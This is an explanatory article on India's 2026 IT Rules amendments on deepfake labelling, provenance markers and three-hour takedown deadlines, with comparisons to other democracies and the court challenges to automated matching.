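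## The 2026 rules on deepfakes and removal within three hours

MeitY made binding rules on deepfakes while a general AI law was still under discussion. It amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. Platforms must now label realistic AI-generated content. They must also obey takedown orders within three hours instead of 36, a limit that applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI.

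Roy commented on both parts in Dey's BBC report that month. He called the result "perhaps the most extreme takedown regime in any democracy" and said compliance would be "nearly impossible" without extensive automation. Dey also paraphrased him as saying that platforms would have little time to judge whether a request was lawful, and that labelling had a good aim but reliable, tamper-proof labels were still being developed. He is not known to have commented publicly on deepfakes before then.

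### What counts as synthetic

*Synthetically generated information* means audio, images or video that someone has made or altered by computer so that it looks real and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for reality. This includes a cloned voice or a realistic picture of a politician at a rally that never took place, but not an obvious cartoon, even one made with AI. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, notes that MeitY also excludes pure text. The labelling duty therefore doesn't apply to an AI-written article with an invented quotation, although officials can still order its removal if it is unlawful.

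The definition excludes routine editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not misrepresent the original. It also excludes presentations, training materials and other documents prepared in good faith, but still covers forged certificates and IDs. Subtitles, translations and audio descriptions are exempt if they don't alter the material part of the recording.

The rules have no separate exemption for satire. A clear parody probably falls outside the definition because nobody would take it for real. But a realistic satirical clip may fool some viewers and amuse others, and the platform has to decide whose reaction to judge it by.

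### Labels and permanent markers

The amendments prohibit some synthetic content outright, including sexual images of children, intimate images shared without consent, forged records and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Services that let users create or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to block the prohibited kinds. The October 2025 draft covered only services that help users create or alter synthetic content. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the final wording could also cover messaging apps and cloud storage.

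All other synthetic content needs a prominent label, either on screen or, for audio, as a spoken notice at the start. The draft rules would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the content, but MeitY dropped that figure after consultation and left the size to the platforms.

Where technically feasible, services must also embed permanent data or another marker that identifies the system used to make the content. The traceability duty for messages, by contrast, is about identifying a person. Platforms may not help users remove the marker. In an FAQ reproduced in *IT Act & Rules*, MeitY gives a "remove watermark" option and an export without metadata as examples of forbidden features.

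Large social networks must also ask users before publication whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is. Checking is hard when the file has no marker, because the platform must then rely on detection software, which can be wrong. If 2% of a million uploads were synthetic, and the software caught 90% of them but also flagged 2% of the genuine ones, the platform would correctly label 18,000 posts and wrongly label 19,600. Nishith Desai Associates expects cautious platforms to label too many posts, until users stop noticing the labels.

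Roy approved of the aim, and WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that trains people to use video as evidence, also told MeitY that it appreciated the government's intent. Good evidence supports Roy's doubts about the technology. One common method is to attach a signed record of a file's origin, but a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip such data on upload. The Washington Post tested the method in October 2025 by uploading a fake video with its origin data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. One video is a very small sample, but the platforms had little excuse, because the file contained the information.

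Another method hides a *watermark*, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. Watermarks generally survive cropping and compression better than attached data, but people can remove them on purpose. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked image watermarks without access to the detectors. After the attack, even the most resistant scheme they tested detected no more than 43% of the marked images. Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, removed 95.7% of the watermarks in a competition with almost no loss of picture quality.

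A forger can use such methods, or an AI model that never adds a mark, no matter which features Indian platforms are forbidden to offer. The labels will therefore work best on content from people who were not trying to deceive anyone. MeitY has since proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video. A clip cut from the middle of a longer video would then keep its label, whereas it would lose a notice shown only at the start, but people could still crop or cover the label.

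### The cut from 36 hours to three

The amendments shortened several deadlines:

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint from a person shown in nude, sexual or faked images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

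Companies had no chance to comment on the three-hour limit. It was not in the October draft and appeared only in the final rules, according to Telecom Live's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful , hurtful’ content within three hours*. The limit covers genuine photographs, written posts and old news clips as well as deepfakes, but some official publicity made it look narrower. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), described a deadline for "AI-generated or deepfake content".

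The notification gave no reason for the new limit, as the British newspaper Eastern Eye noted. A few months earlier, the IT minister had presented the 36-hour limit to Parliament as part of an effort to give the law "more teeth", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*. Officials later explained that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). MeitY justifies the amendments as a whole by citing the harm that deepfakes do through fraud, sexual abuse and misinformation.

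There is a good case for speed. During the 2024 general election, a fake video showed the opposition politician Manish Tewari giving inflammatory speeches in Haryanvi, a language he doesn't speak. It spread through constituencies before fact-checkers caught up with it, according to Outlook Business' *Game of Shadows*. Suppose such a clip appears 48 hours before polls open and officials send an order six hours later. The platform could have left it up until six hours before voting under the old limit, but must now remove it by 39 hours before. Each hour can matter as much to a victim of faked sexual images.

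The three hours begin when the platform receives the order, so acting faster makes little difference if officials take two days to notice a clip and write the order. The argument about viral fakes also supports a short limit only for those fakes, but the government applied the limit to everything.

### How the limit compares with other democracies

Roy's "most extreme" claim is wrong if it refers to speed alone. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to remove material after an order. But it is much narrower than India's rules. It exempts material published for journalism, research, education or art, and does not oblige companies to use automated tools. An authority must normally give a company 12 hours' notice of the procedure before sending it a first order. For other illegal content, the EU's Digital Services Act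 requires prompt action but sets no deadline in hours.

India's three-hour limit applies to content that is unlawful under any Indian statute. For intimate images, India allows two hours after a complaint from the person shown, while a 2025 US law allows 48. Indonesia's limits are closer to India's, at 24 hours for most removal requests and four for urgent ones, including those for content that disturbs public order.

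No other democracy is known to combine such a short limit with such broad coverage, so Roy's claim, which he qualified with "perhaps", is plausible as a judgement on the whole regime. It is weaker as a claim about how much content is restricted. In the first half of 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 27.1 million items worldwide under local laws. India and Indonesia together accounted for about 96% of them, according to Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*. India accounted for 5.44 million, which leaves more than 20 million for Indonesia.

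### An order at two in the morning

Suppose a police officer in Maharashtra sends a video platform a notice at 2 a.m. about a 12-minute clip in Marathi, in which an activist accuses a local official of taking bribes. The officer says the clip is defamatory and threatens public order, and the platform has until 5 a.m. to remove it.

The night team must first check that the notice is genuine. Forged legal notices have already shown the danger of acting on a request before verifying it, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Can fake legal notices silence online journalism in India?*. Someone who understands Marathi then has to watch the clip. By now it may be 3.30 a.m. A lawyer must look up the offences named in the notice and decide whether the clip fits them. A true accusation made for the public good is not criminal defamation in India, so the answer depends on whether the official took the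 bribes. The activist may have documents that prove it, but is asleep and can't provide them yet.

A company with lawyers in California, where it is early afternoon on Monday, can do the reading and some of the legal research. It doesn't have time to wait for the activist's evidence, question the police about theirs or get a ruling from a judge. Under the old limit it would have had until 2 p.m. on Wednesday, enough time for at least the first two. Roy's point about judging requests is strongest for cases like this one, where the lawfulness of a post depends on facts outside it. An obviously faked nude image needs much less investigation.

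The incentives also favour removal. If the platform wrongly leaves the clip up, it risks losing its safe harbour. Removing a lawful clip carries less risk, because the new rule 2(1B) confirms that removals made in compliance with the rules don't endanger that protection, as Sourav (2026) explains in *India Notifies 2026 IT Rules to Regulate AI and Deepfakes*. The platform can review and restore the clip later, but by then the activist may have lost the audience.

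A defender of the limit could answer that judging the law isn't the platform's job, since notices must come from a court or an authorised officer. The officer must give reasons, and a police officer must rank at least deputy inspector general, which should filter out careless requests. But the officer works for the same state that the post may criticise, and an officer's notice needs no independent approval before the content is removed. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar rule with a one-hour limit, partly because a platform could not get a judge's decision before it had to comply.

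### Automation since February

Roy's phrase "nearly impossible" is close to that of Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer who told Eastern Eye that removal within three hours was "practically impossible". Karmakar is a partner at Panag & Babu, a law firm that signed the 2023 data protection submission with Roy's employer, so the two opinions come from overlapping professional circles.

The number of orders gives a rough idea of how many reviewers platforms would need. Sinha reports that Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities. That is about 81 an hour across all platforms. If each took a reviewer 15 minutes, about 20 people would have to be on duty at any time, which would require roughly 85 full-time staff. Companies the size of Meta and Google can afford that. Orders sometimes peak suddenly above the average,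 though, and The Wire describes how the home ministry's Sahyog portal lets police officials send them in bulk. Reviewers would also need to cover many languages. For a large platform, compliance without much automation therefore looks expensive rather than nearly impossible, and Roy's description fits smaller companies better.

Large platforms had to automate anyway, because the February amendments made automated tools compulsory under Rule 4(4), which had previously asked platforms only to "endeavour" to use them. Platforms must now find and block any content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under an official order. Meta's restrictions in India rose more than 130-fold, from 41,357 in the second half of 2025 to 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. Roy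 was right that the rules would bring extensive automation, but most of it seems to result from the matching duty, which he is not known to have mentioned. The figures cover only Meta. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) reports that X has stopped publishing its takedown data.

Even a system that only matches copies, rather than judging new posts, can block lawful material, because the same picture can be unlawful in one post and harmless in another. If an official orders the removal of a politician's photograph with a forged quotation beneath it, a system that matches only the photograph will also block a birthday greeting that uses it. This may have happened to the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta blocked a series of its posts in India, including birthday greetings,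 wedding invitations and tributes. The organisation says their only common feature was the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Meta later restored some of the posts and said it was still refining the system.

Journalists lost posts too. In *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters*, Ali (2026) reports that Meta cited the IT Rules when it restricted several news outlets and independent reporters over their coverage of a protest. Instagram also restricted political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October.

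The government has itself complained about automated moderation. In August, MeitY summoned Meta executives after Facebook briefly removed a post by Prime Minister Narendra Modi (Patel, 2026, *Meta faces India scrutiny over takedown of Modi post, CSAM ads*). Officials told the company that sensitive cases needed a "human-in-the-loop", Outlook Business reported. Human review is difficult to combine with a three-hour limit and compulsory matching. In Parliament the same month, a junior minister defended the labels and the shorter deadlines as a response to deepfakes (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes*).

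Two challenges to rule 4(4) are now before the Delhi High Court. The legal news site LiveLaw sued after Instagram took down two of its short videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and on 19 November the court asked the other parties to respond (LiveLaw, 2026). The Youth Congress filed a petition on 25 November. Meta replied that the organisation should have gone to Meta's grievance officer first, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). The next hearing in that case is on 18 January 2027. If the court strikes down rule 4(4), platforms will no longer have to block copies automatically, but the three-hour limit, which is in a different rule, could remain in force.
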